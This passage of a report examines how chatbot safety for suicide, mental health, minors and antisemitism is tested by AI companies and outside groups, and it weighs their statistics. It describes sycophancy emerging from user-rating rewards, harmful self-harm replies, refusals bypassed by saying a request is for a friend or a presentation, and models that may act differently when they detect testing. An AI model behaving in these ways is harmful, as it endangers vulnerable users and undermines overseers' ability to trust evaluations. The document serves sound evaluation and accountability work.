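The clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two measurements used the August 15 version of GPT-5 as the baseline. If OpenAI was right in August that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by at least 25%, the August model would give at most 75 poor responses for every 100 from GPT-4o, and a further cut of 65% would leave about 26. That would be a 74% improvement on GPT-4o, almost twice the 39% that clinicians found for psychosis and mania.

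The figures describe different conversations, so they don't contradict each other. But the clinicians either reviewed harder cases or judged more strictly than OpenAI's other methods did, and the second would be much more worrying.

The two evaluations also rank OpenAI's improvements differently. Responses about self-harm improved least on the automated test but most in the clinicians' evaluation. The different baselines may explain this.

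The October model did better on all three measurements, which is fairly good evidence that it was an improvement. The size of the improvement is far less certain. OpenAI gave no starting failure rate for the clinicians' reviews or for production traffic, so nobody can convert those percentages into a number of bad replies.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

In the system card addendum it published alongside the report, OpenAI says its main measure checks that the model did not produce output the company's policies disallow. The addendum's scores for mental health (0.273 and 0.926) and emotional reliance (0.507 and 0.976) correspond to the compliance rates in the report. The "92% compliant" figure therefore seems to mean that 92% of responses avoided disallowed content, so a cold or useless reply might well count as compliant.

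The compliance rate also doesn't measure severity. A clumsy sentence and an encouragement to die would each count as one failure. A developer could therefore improve a model's rate by fixing hundreds of mild failures, even if the few worst ones remained.

The self-harm figures also differ between the report and the addendum. In the report, the score rose from 77% to 91%. In the addendum, the score for conversations about suicidal intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and the score for requests for self-harm instructions rose from 0.805 to 0.890. The addendum's scores imply that failures fell by 47% and 44%, compared with 61% in the report. OpenAI may have combined or defined the tests differently, but it doesn't explain the difference in either document.

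### The update that passed

A company can also run all its tests and still miss a problem, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

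The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, especially those of behavior. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version liked it, but this was weak reassurance, because a test based on what users like can hardly detect that a model is too agreeable.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". Some of its researchers were working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary users, such as someone who asks whether his theory is brilliant.

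OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In those few days the model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, in ways OpenAI says it did not intend.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other results looked good. But a new test only protects users against a problem the company already knows about. The expert testers were useful in April because they could notice a problem nobody had thought to measure.

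### When the test finds a problem

By November 2025 OpenAI had tests for emotional reliance and for delusion, psychosis and mania, and the tests detected a problem before a launch. GPT-5.1 Instant, the successor to the October model, scored 0.883 on mental health, down from 0.944, and 0.945 on emotional reliance, down from 0.986.

OpenAI described both declines as slight, which is true in percentage points. But the failure rate roughly doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. In October, OpenAI had put the relative improvement in its headline. Two weeks later, its description of the declines fit only the absolute change. Both measures are legitimate, but switching between them can make a company's gains look large and its losses small.

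OpenAI also measured GPT-5.1 in A/B tests with real users. The results suggested that it did slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance. Statistical confidence in both results was low because bad replies in sensitive conversations are rare and the tests were small.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant anyway. This may have been reasonable, since the model still scored far better on both subjects than the August GPT-5 had. The decision is hard to judge against the promise OpenAI made in May, because the company did not say what score would have blocked the launch.

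The same document shows how unstable the scores can be. OpenAI listed the August and October models again, and several of their scores had changed:

| Test | August GPT-5, as reported in October | October GPT-5, as reported in October | August GPT-5, as reported in November | October GPT-5, as reported in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 0.251 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 0.688 | 0.986 |
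| Suicidal intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.943 |

The large improvements on mental health and emotional reliance remained. The October figures had also shown failures on suicidal intent falling by nearly half, but that improvement disappeared. OpenAI had warned in October that its new tests might evolve, and the prompts or the grader may have changed, but it did not explain the differences.

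OpenAI has claimed that reasoning models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. The November mental health scores support that claim for the models available when OpenAI made it, but not for those available about a month later. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.466, well above the ordinary August model, but the ordinary October model scored twice as high as the reasoning one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

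The current system cards are much longer than those of 2025, and their mental health tests are better designed. OpenAI and Anthropic now also use an AI model to play the user, so that each reply affects what the "user" writes next, whereas a fixed conversation only tests how a model replies to words already written. The new tests are closer to what happened to Brooks, whose belief grew through hundreds of replies.

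OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from simulated conversations on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, the last of which covers delusions. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three categories. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card later in the month it was published, showed no statistically significant change from the versions they replaced. OpenAI also tested conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may be planning self-harm or violence. It ran these with and without the safety summaries it had introduced in May, and Astra improved on every set.

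Anthropic's tests use a similar method. Its policy experts write a description of an imaginary user, including the person's aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays the part. Anthropic scores the model being tested both through the API with no system prompt and with a near-final version of the Claude app's instructions. Neither configuration includes the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production.

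| Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | Claude app's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety, single messages | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, whole conversations | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

When tested through the API, the same model behaved inappropriately at some point in 40% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. A company that published only the single-message scores would leave out this result and appear to have almost solved the problem. The app's instructions cut the rate to 6%, but other companies that build chatbots on the API must write their own safeguards, which Anthropic urges them to do.

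The margins of error are wide. If they are ordinary 95% margins, the results for suicide and self-harm contain about as much information as 50 independent conversations would. The 100% score for child safety is consistent with a true failure rate of a percent or two. The scores also describe an older model, since Anthropic announced a newer one on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

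Readers can't safely compare the two companies' scores for simulated conversations. OpenAI reports the share of the chatbot's messages that follow its policies, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations with appropriate behavior throughout. If each reply independently had a 98% chance of being acceptable, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 67% chance of containing no failure (0.98²⁰). OpenAI's method would then give a score of 98% and Anthropic's a score of 67% for the same behavior.

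The two companies also test different things concerning minors. OpenAI tests how its models treat teenage users in six areas: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the card, presents this as applying age-appropriate boundaries "more consistently for users under 18".

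OpenAI ran those tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so they can't show what happens when the age check mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult. Anthropic's consumer app is only for adults. Its child safety tests largely concern people who might exploit children, such as someone who asks for details of grooming tactics while claiming an academic purpose, so a perfect score would not show that Claude is suitable for a child.

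Neither card shows how a model behaves when it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI looked for signs of this awareness in simulated coding tasks and found them in the reasoning behind 8.83% of Astra's runs, compared with 0.75% of the original traffic. The rate may differ in conversations about suicide, but a model that recognizes an artificial user might be more careful with it than with a real one.

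The cards are not evidence about Gemini, Grok or Meta AI, whose developers choose their own tests and decide what to publish.

### The case for company testing

These documents contain plenty of unflattering results, even though companies have obvious reasons to publish flattering ones. Anthropic voluntarily reported that its new model, when accessed through the API, failed 40% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In its card for the previous generation, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had got worse in some conversations on the same subject. OpenAI reported the declines in GPT-5.1 on the day it announced the model. The companies could still be disclosing results selectively.

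On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. HealthBench is public, so an outsider could in principle have found the error, but only OpenAI could notice a similar mistake in its private tests of self-harm or delusion.

OpenAI's greatest advantage in testing is its access to real conversations. It can draw hard cases from conversations that went wrong and then check whether an update helped, while independent testers have to imagine how a person in crisis writes.

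Only a model's developer can be sure of testing it before release, and only the developer can fix the problems found. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic had policy experts read the test transcripts as well as count the failures. The experts considered it an improvement that the model was more likely than its predecessor to ask people directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. They also found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, even in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human help.

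Anthropic added language to the app's instructions to address this and reports that the change partly worked. An outside group might have noticed the same weakness, but probably not until after launch, and it could then only have asked Anthropic to fix it.

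## What have independent testers found?

Since mid-2025, independent testers have tested most of the major chatbots. They have generally found that safeguards work best when a dangerous request is obvious, and worst when it is disguised or emerges slowly. Testers can ask questions a company might prefer to avoid and publish the answers without its permission, but they can't delay a launch or fix a model, and they almost never see real users' conversations.

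### Who the testers are

Campaign groups, such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), test chatbots on the harms they campaign against. They tend to choose prompts likely to expose those harms, which helps them find failures but makes it hard to estimate how common those failures are. Consumer reviewers rate products for parents. The most prominent is Common Sense Media, whose Youth AI Safety Institute now runs its assessments. Academics are usually slower, but they describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

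Reporters can run tests themselves or check other people's transcripts. State investigators, like those who found the fake psychiatrist on Character.AI, can use a transcript to start a lawsuit and then demand the company's internal records.

Companies also test their rivals' chatbots. Contractors for Meta reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). A company of Meta's size can afford far more testing than a nonprofit can, and it knows from its own products where chatbots tend to fail. But parents can't count on seeing the results, since a company has little reason to publish a comparison in which its own chatbot does badly.

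### How they test

The most realistic way to test a chatbot is to open an account as, say, a 14-year-old and type into the app, because the tester then gets the same instructions, filters and age settings as a teenager would. But accounts take time to set up, and companies' defenses against bots make the work hard to automate. Torney writes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a full assessment by his team at the Youth AI Safety Institute can take weeks. He concedes that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product".

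Sending a scripted persona's messages through the API is much faster, but Torney warns that this bypasses the app's protections, so the test may score a version of the product that no teenager has used. In longer simulations, a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each reply, as in the newer company tests. Clinicians can grade the replies directly, or grade a sample to check whether an automated grader can be trusted with the rest.

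### Posing as teenagers

In July 2025, researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened three ChatGPT accounts, posing as 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each and allowed up to two hours for each conversation. The center's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. The first harmful answer came within two minutes. ChatGPT later wrote goodbye letters for the depressed girl and a dangerously restrictive diet for the girl fixated on losing weight. When it refused a request, the researchers easily got around the refusal by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation.

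They also sent each prompt through the API 20 times and labeled the 1,200 responses by hand. They judged 638 harmful, which is the source of the widely reported 53% figure.

That figure depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. For 24 of the 60 prompts, none of the 20 responses was harmful. The other 36 produced all 638 harmful responses in 720 attempts, a rate of 89%. A different list of 60 could easily have given an overall rate of 30% or 70%. Many of the prompts were alarming, but the list also included questions about whether steroids make people taller and which foods relieve stress.

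The 53% also doesn't measure how ChatGPT treats children. Only one of the 60 prompts states the user's age, and the API test didn't use a teenager's account, so for most prompts the model could have been answering an adult. The conversations in the app are better evidence of how it treats children, but there were only three.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to more of its prompts in the app (45) than through the API (36), whereas Kirgis and colleagues found that the model behaved better in the app. The Center suggests that hidden instructions may have made the app more compliant. A simpler explanation is that its researchers could argue with a refusal in the app, while the API test only repeated the original prompts.

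The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. According to its report, carried by Euronews (2025), ChatGPT typically warned against risky behavior and then gave detailed, personalized plans anyway. CBS News notes that it also frequently shared helpful information such as a crisis hotline, which resembles the pattern both sides describe in the Raine case. OpenAI replied that it was still refining how ChatGPT can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations", according to Global News. The company introduced parental controls less than two months later.

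Common Sense Media uses a broader set of tests. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers pose as curious, vulnerable and provocative teenagers and often repeat the same prompt. They judge the product against eight principles and up to five "Red Lines", which cover suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and beliefs detached from reality. To pass, a product must currently recognize at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

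The overall rating, which runs from Minimal to Unacceptable, is a judgment rather than an average. A severe harm that occurs often enough determines the rating, however well the product does elsewhere. This is sensible for parents, who would not accept a dangerous answer about suicide because the homework help was excellent. But it also means two products with the same rating may have very different problems.

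Grok's problems were unusually widespread. For Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), testers used accounts for users aged 13 to 17 in the app, on the website and on X between November 2025 and January 2026. Even with "Kids Mode" on, Grok used sexually violent language and explained dangerous ideas in detail. In long conversations, a red panda character meant for teenagers began answering in the voices of adult companions and allowed erotic roleplay. Grok responded appropriately only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. Torney called Grok "among the worst we've seen", according to Common Sense Media.

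After xAI restricted Grok's editing of real people's photos in mid-January, the testers tried again and still found it relatively easy to make revealing images of real people, even with a free account. This matches the reports from users in Britain, France and Belgium. The assessment describes Grok as it was on January 16, so it doesn't show whether the restrictions worked a month later. X and xAI blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking". That explanation doesn't fit these tests very well, because the testers avoided tricks too sophisticated for most teenagers.

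Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini High risk and described them as adult products with some extra safety features. Its *AI Toys* (2026) rated AI toys Unacceptable. In July 2026 the organization gave the same rating to the AI answers in Google Search, which it said repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis (Common Sense Media, 2026). Parents and schools can turn off the Gemini app but not the AI answers in Search.

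In the largest recent test, the Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. It found in October 2026 that ChatGPT failed to give a crisis referral in more than one in four cases that warranted one. OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

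Claude did better. Common Sense Media's *Claude* (2026) rated it a Moderate risk, even though Anthropic restricts it to adults and so has less reason to design it for teenagers. The reviewers still advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice or emotional support.

These ratings are much harsher than they were two years ago. Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks* (August 2024) gave Gemini a Low rating and Claude a Minimal one. Since then, both chatbots have gained features and attracted more young users, and Common Sense Media has probably become stricter as the harms have become better known, so the harsher ratings don't show that both chatbots became more dangerous.

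### Long conversations with simulated patients

Testers can use fake teenage accounts to see how a product responds to a handful of personas, but trying dozens of conditions on many chatbots this way would take a huge staff. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They created 30 imaginary users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission to do something risky.

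Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine models, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The researchers told it to try to draw out a failure without ever asking outright for dangerous instructions. AI graders, also Claude models, then scored the chatbots' behavior from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The study's value depends on whether clinicians would agree with those scores. The researchers had 27 doctors rate 375 of the exchanges without knowing which model had written the replies. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the automated grader's was 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange.

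The grader therefore agreed with a doctor at least as well as another doctor did. This supports using the grader to compare chatbots, but gives little reason to trust its score for any single reply. The result also shows how much doctors disagree about what counts as harmful, which OpenAI's own reviewers also disagreed about.

The phrase "clinically validated" in the paper's title seems a little generous. Only ten of the doctors reported a specialty: six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anesthesiologist. The other 17 may have included psychiatrists. A psychiatrist on the research team also rated a third of the conversations and agreed with the grader more closely, at 0.73 on a related measure, but he had helped design the imaginary users.

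Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. The graders scored at least one reply 7 or higher before the final exchange in roughly 70% of the conversations with the other eight models, and in two of Claude's 90 conversations.

Claude ranked first in a test where it also played the user and graded the answers, which could have favored it. When GPT-5.2 regraded the same conversations, its scores correlated at 0.91 with the original ones, so biased grading probably isn't the explanation. The researchers also retested Claude with GPT-5 as both user and grader, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They say this rules out an advantage from using related models, but it doesn't fully do so, because they compared the 1.9 with scores other chatbots had received when Claude played the user. The test with GPT-5 may have been easier, and they would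 have had to run all nine models through it to find out.

Concerning behavior increased as conversations went on, most steeply with users simulating mania or psychosis. The researchers also replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies were safer than they would otherwise have been, by an average of 0.41 points on a ten-point scale. The improvement is small, but it is evidence that a bad reply makes later bad replies more likely.

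The researchers describe their results as a "risk floor", because real patients are more varied than 30 profiles and may run into failures the test missed. But they designed the simulated users to try to make the chatbots fail, and tested the models through the API, without the apps' safeguards. Both choices probably made the chatbots look worse than they would in ordinary use. The results are more useful for comparing models under pressure than for estimating how often patients come to harm.

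### Hatred and violence

The ADL's index covers a different danger, that chatbots will repeat or strengthen hateful ideas. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 interactions that the organization ran on 37 topics between August and October 2025. Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism* reports 4,181 interactions with each model. Both people and AI models graded the answers.

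Claude scored 80 out of 100 on ADL's index for countering antisemitism, ahead of ChatGPT (57), DeepSeek (50), Gemini (49), Llama (31) and Grok (21), according to Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism*. ADL's announcement includes no replies from the companies.

On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on summarizing documents. Some supplied arguments that Jews control the financial system without mentioning that the theory is harmful or offering a counterargument. The summary task is realistic, since people often use chatbots to summarize things. But a faithful summary of a hateful document has to include its hateful claims, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should add a rebuttal the user didn't request.

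The scores also depend on where ADL draws the line between antisemitism and criticism of Israel. It graded answers about both Zionism and older slurs against Jews, and the models generally handled the slurs better. Drawing the line elsewhere would change the scores, but the gap between Claude and Grok is large enough that it would probably remain.

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested whether chatbots would help users who seemed to be planning public violence. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that eight in ten of the chatbots regularly helped. Claude did much better than the others, and Character.AI did badly. Gizmodo cautions that the findings seem limited in scope and statistical rigor, so they are better evidence that such failures occur than of how often they occur.

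### Where the results agree

The table puts the main comparisons side by side. The ratings of ChatGPT-5 come from a summary by Tech Policy Press.

| Chatbot | ADL index (higher is better) | Simulated patients: concerning behavior (lower is better) | Common Sense Media's risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80 | 1.02 (Sonnet 4.5) | Moderate |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 3.02 (GPT-5) | High for ChatGPT-5, Unacceptable for ChatGPT for Teens |
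| Gemini | 49 | Between GPT-5 and Grok 4 | High for the children's and teenagers' versions |
| Grok | 21 | Highest of the nine models (Grok 4) | Unacceptable |

Three groups of testers with different standards and methods put Claude first. Two of them put Grok last, and Common Sense Media gave both Grok and ChatGPT for Teens its worst possible rating. This agreement is much better evidence than any single ranking, because a flaw in one test is unlikely to appear in all three. The order of ChatGPT and Gemini is less certain.

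Even Claude's lead is limited to particular versions. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 was much less consistent with the simulated patients than Sonnet 4.5. Claude also did worse on Anthropic's own tests than on the outside ones. Sonnet 4.5 was nearly perfect with the simulated patients, but the newer Fable 5.1, accessed through the API, failed 40% of Anthropic's long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. A top score in an outside comparison may only mean that the test was too easy to reveal a model's remaining problems.

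Except for Grok, newer models generally did better with the simulated patients than older models from the same company. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app. The trend is encouraging, but the teenage accounts show that a product can still be unsafe after its model improves.

Chatbots also failed in similar ways across these tests. Grok responded properly to explicit statements about self-harm but missed less direct ones. GPT-4o refused some requests until the researchers pretended the information was for a school presentation. The models in the ADL index rejected conspiracy theories more reliably in a survey than in a summary, and chatbots behaved worse as conversations with simulated patients went on. A company that tests mainly with blunt, single questions will therefore tend to overestimate its chatbot's safety.

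### What outside tests can't show

None of these testers had access to the developers' records of user conversations. They can show that a chatbot fails under certain conditions and compare it with others under the same conditions, but they can't tell how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. A chatbot that fails on half of a campaign group's prompts could rarely fail for most users, because they never type anything like those prompts, but it could fail often for the few who do.

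Results from outside testers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default within weeks of *Fake Friend*, and the group later compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. ADL published its scores three months after its testing ended and warned that they "capture a moment in time". All nine models in the study of simulated patients now have successors. An old result can still show that a company released a product with a serious fault, but it is weak evidence about the current version.

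Small samples matter most when a test finds nothing wrong. If a chatbot passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the same reason, one user's trouble-free record is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

If a tester tried 4,000 prompts, about as many as in the test of ChatGPT for Teens, and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 4,000, or 0.075%. If a billion users each had one conversation of that kind, as many as 750,000 could go wrong.

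Most users don't have such conversations, so a more realistic calculation starts with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or 1.5 million people out of a billion users. If each had one such conversation, a failure rate of 0.075% would mean about 1,100 failures a week. A tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million.

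By comparison, a chatbot that just met Common Sense Media's 95% threshold for recognizing clear crisis disclosures could miss 75,000 of those 1.5 million people, even though the threshold is high relative to how the products have performed.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble users' real conversations. Running 200 prompts 20 times each also gives 4,000 trials, but *Fake Friend* suggests that a chatbot tends to handle the same prompt the same way. In the worst case, these trials would provide little more information than 200 would, and the upper limit would be 1.5% instead of 0.075%. Testers who want to show that a chatbot is safe would learn more from thousands of different prompts than from repeating a few hundred.

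## Why do company tests and outside tests of the same product disagree?

Careful tests of the same chatbot can reach opposite conclusions, often because the testers mean different things by "safe" or "works". Two disputes over ChatGPT are examples. In one, a campaign group reported that a new model was more dangerous than the one it replaced. In the other, testers told parents not to let teenagers use a product that OpenAI had designed for teenagers. OpenAI rejected both findings, and some of its objections were good.

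### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a safety advance when it released the model in August 2025. One change was a feature it called "safe-completion". According to Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, the model would try to give the most helpful answer it could within safety limits, instead of simply refusing.

On October 14 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published *Fake Friend*, reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o. It had sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%).

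Landymore, in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, called GPT-5 "demonstrably a step backwards". MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarized the finding as "significantly more harmful responses". The two totals don't support wording that strong.

Suppose the two sets of 120 answers are independent samples. Together they contain 115 harmful answers out of 240, or 47.9%. If both models had that rate, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.479 × 0.521 × (1/120 + 1/120)), or about 6.4 percentage points. The actual gap is 9.2 points, a *z* score of about 1.4, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. Two equally harmful models would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time.

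This calculation is too crude, though, because both models answered the same prompts. A better test uses only the prompts on which exactly one model gave a harmful answer. If GPT-5 alone did so on *b* prompts and GPT-4o alone did so on *c* prompts, the score is (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*). We can calculate from the published totals that *b* − *c* is 11, but we can't calculate *b* + *c*.

If the models differed on 15 prompts, with GPT-5 worse on 13 and GPT-4o worse on 2, the score would be 2.8, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If they differed on 61, split 36 to 25, the score would again be 1.4. We would expect about 61 differences if the two models' failures were unrelated. Real models tend to fail on similar prompts, so the Center may well have been right about these 120 prompts, but readers need the prompt-by-prompt results to know.

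In the press coverage, Landymore lists several requests that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 answered. These examples were chosen to show GPT-5 doing worse, so we can't use them to estimate how often GPT-4o did worse.

The Center also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That difference is far too large to be chance. The Center sees it as trading safety for user retention, but how much the change in behavior matters depends on what the model was offering to do next.

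### What OpenAI's reply left open

OpenAI told The Guardian that the study "does not reflect the latest improvements made to ChatGPT in early October", which included an updated GPT-5, automatic routing to safer models and parental controls. It also said the Center had used the API rather than the ChatGPT app, which has more safeguards.

Both points are fair, but neither shows that the Center was wrong. When Kirgis and colleagues compared the app with the API, GPT-4o behaved much better in the app, but GPT-5 behaved slightly worse there. So testing in the app might have made GPT-5 look better or worse, and someone would have to run the prompts there to find out.

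The objection about dates defends only the October version. People had been using the August version of GPT-5 for nearly two months, and OpenAI didn't address in its reply whether that version was worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI's own figures, published later in October, showed the August version meeting the company's standard in barely a quarter of its difficult mental health test conversations. That test didn't include a comparison with GPT-4o, but the result makes the Center's concern look reasonable.

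Disagreements over safe-completion, which replaces refusals with partial answers, are harder to resolve. When the Center asked for a fictional suicide note, GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 offered to help "in a safe and creative way". The Center counted this sort of answer as a failure. OpenAI could say that it built the model to help a novelist while withholding anything dangerous. A model with this feature will nearly always do badly on a test that treats refusal as the right response. More data could show whether partial answers lead people to harm, but it can't settle which standard is better.

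A partial replication makes the Center's percentages look less reliable. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sent 30 of the Center's prompts to GPT-5 through the API, 100 times each, and GPT-4o graded 20% of the answers as harmful. When the researchers added in a follow-up that the request was for a presentation, the rate rose to 31%, still far below the Center's 53%. The gap could come from the smaller set of prompts, the grader, or changes to the model behind the API. The study didn't test GPT-4o's own answers to these prompts, so it can't show which of the two models was safer.

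### ChatGPT for Teens

The second dispute involved a much larger test, in the real app. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two rounds of testing, one before the August 18 launch (July 13 to August 17) and one after it (August 25 to September 28). The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round, then rated the product an unacceptable risk.

The testers found that ChatGPT generally refused to give dangerous instructions about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and that it refused romantic and sexual roleplay. They based the rating mostly on its failure to bring in outside help, and on features meant to reassure parents that did less than parents would expect.

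Common Sense Media, whose funders include OpenAI, showed the company a draft before publication. In *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed rigorous independent evaluation but didn't believe the testing reflected how the safeguards "work in practice". Better evidence could resolve only some of the four main points of disagreement.

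### Parental alerts

At the launch, OpenAI announced new alerts to linked parents about eating disorders, in addition to its existing ones. The new alerts didn't start until September 10, according to the assessment.

The testers received no alerts on more than a dozen new, free accounts with no history. They had linked each account to a parent's account, then posed as teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures.

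The testers received only four alerts in the whole assessment, all for accounts they had used for weeks. One of those accounts had sent 541 prompts that child psychiatrists judged to warrant crisis resources. It produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, a different account sent 251 such prompts and also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager says.

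OpenAI's explanation was that alerts don't work until the accounts have been linked for about three hours. The company said in the Associated Press story *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), carried by ABC News, that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before then. Tom Siegel, who leads the Youth AI Safety Institute, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

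OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of troubling conversations and had also been linked for weeks, so either difference could explain why the new accounts produced none. At least some of the older accounts were also on paid plans, while the new ones were free. Only the results from accounts past the three-hour mark clearly count against OpenAI's explanation, and Common Sense Media doesn't say how many of those there were. If there were five, a system that caught 45% of such cases would miss all five about one time in twenty.

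But the delay doesn't explain an alert that came three days after the first disclosure. Parents also had no good way of knowing about the delay, which would matter to anyone who linked accounts because they were frightened for their child that evening. An earlier help page, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, says that alerts are on by default when accounts are linked and mentions no wait. The current one, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, warns that it may take "up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent. Common Sense Media says that OpenAI added the requirement after reviewing the assessment.

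A fairly cheap experiment could settle the factual question. Testers could link 40 new accounts on the same day, leave them linked for a month, and fill half with troubled conversations and half with homework. They would then make the same disclosure on all 40. If only the troubled accounts produced alerts, Common Sense Media's explanation would be right. If nearly all 40 did, the original result was mostly due to timing.

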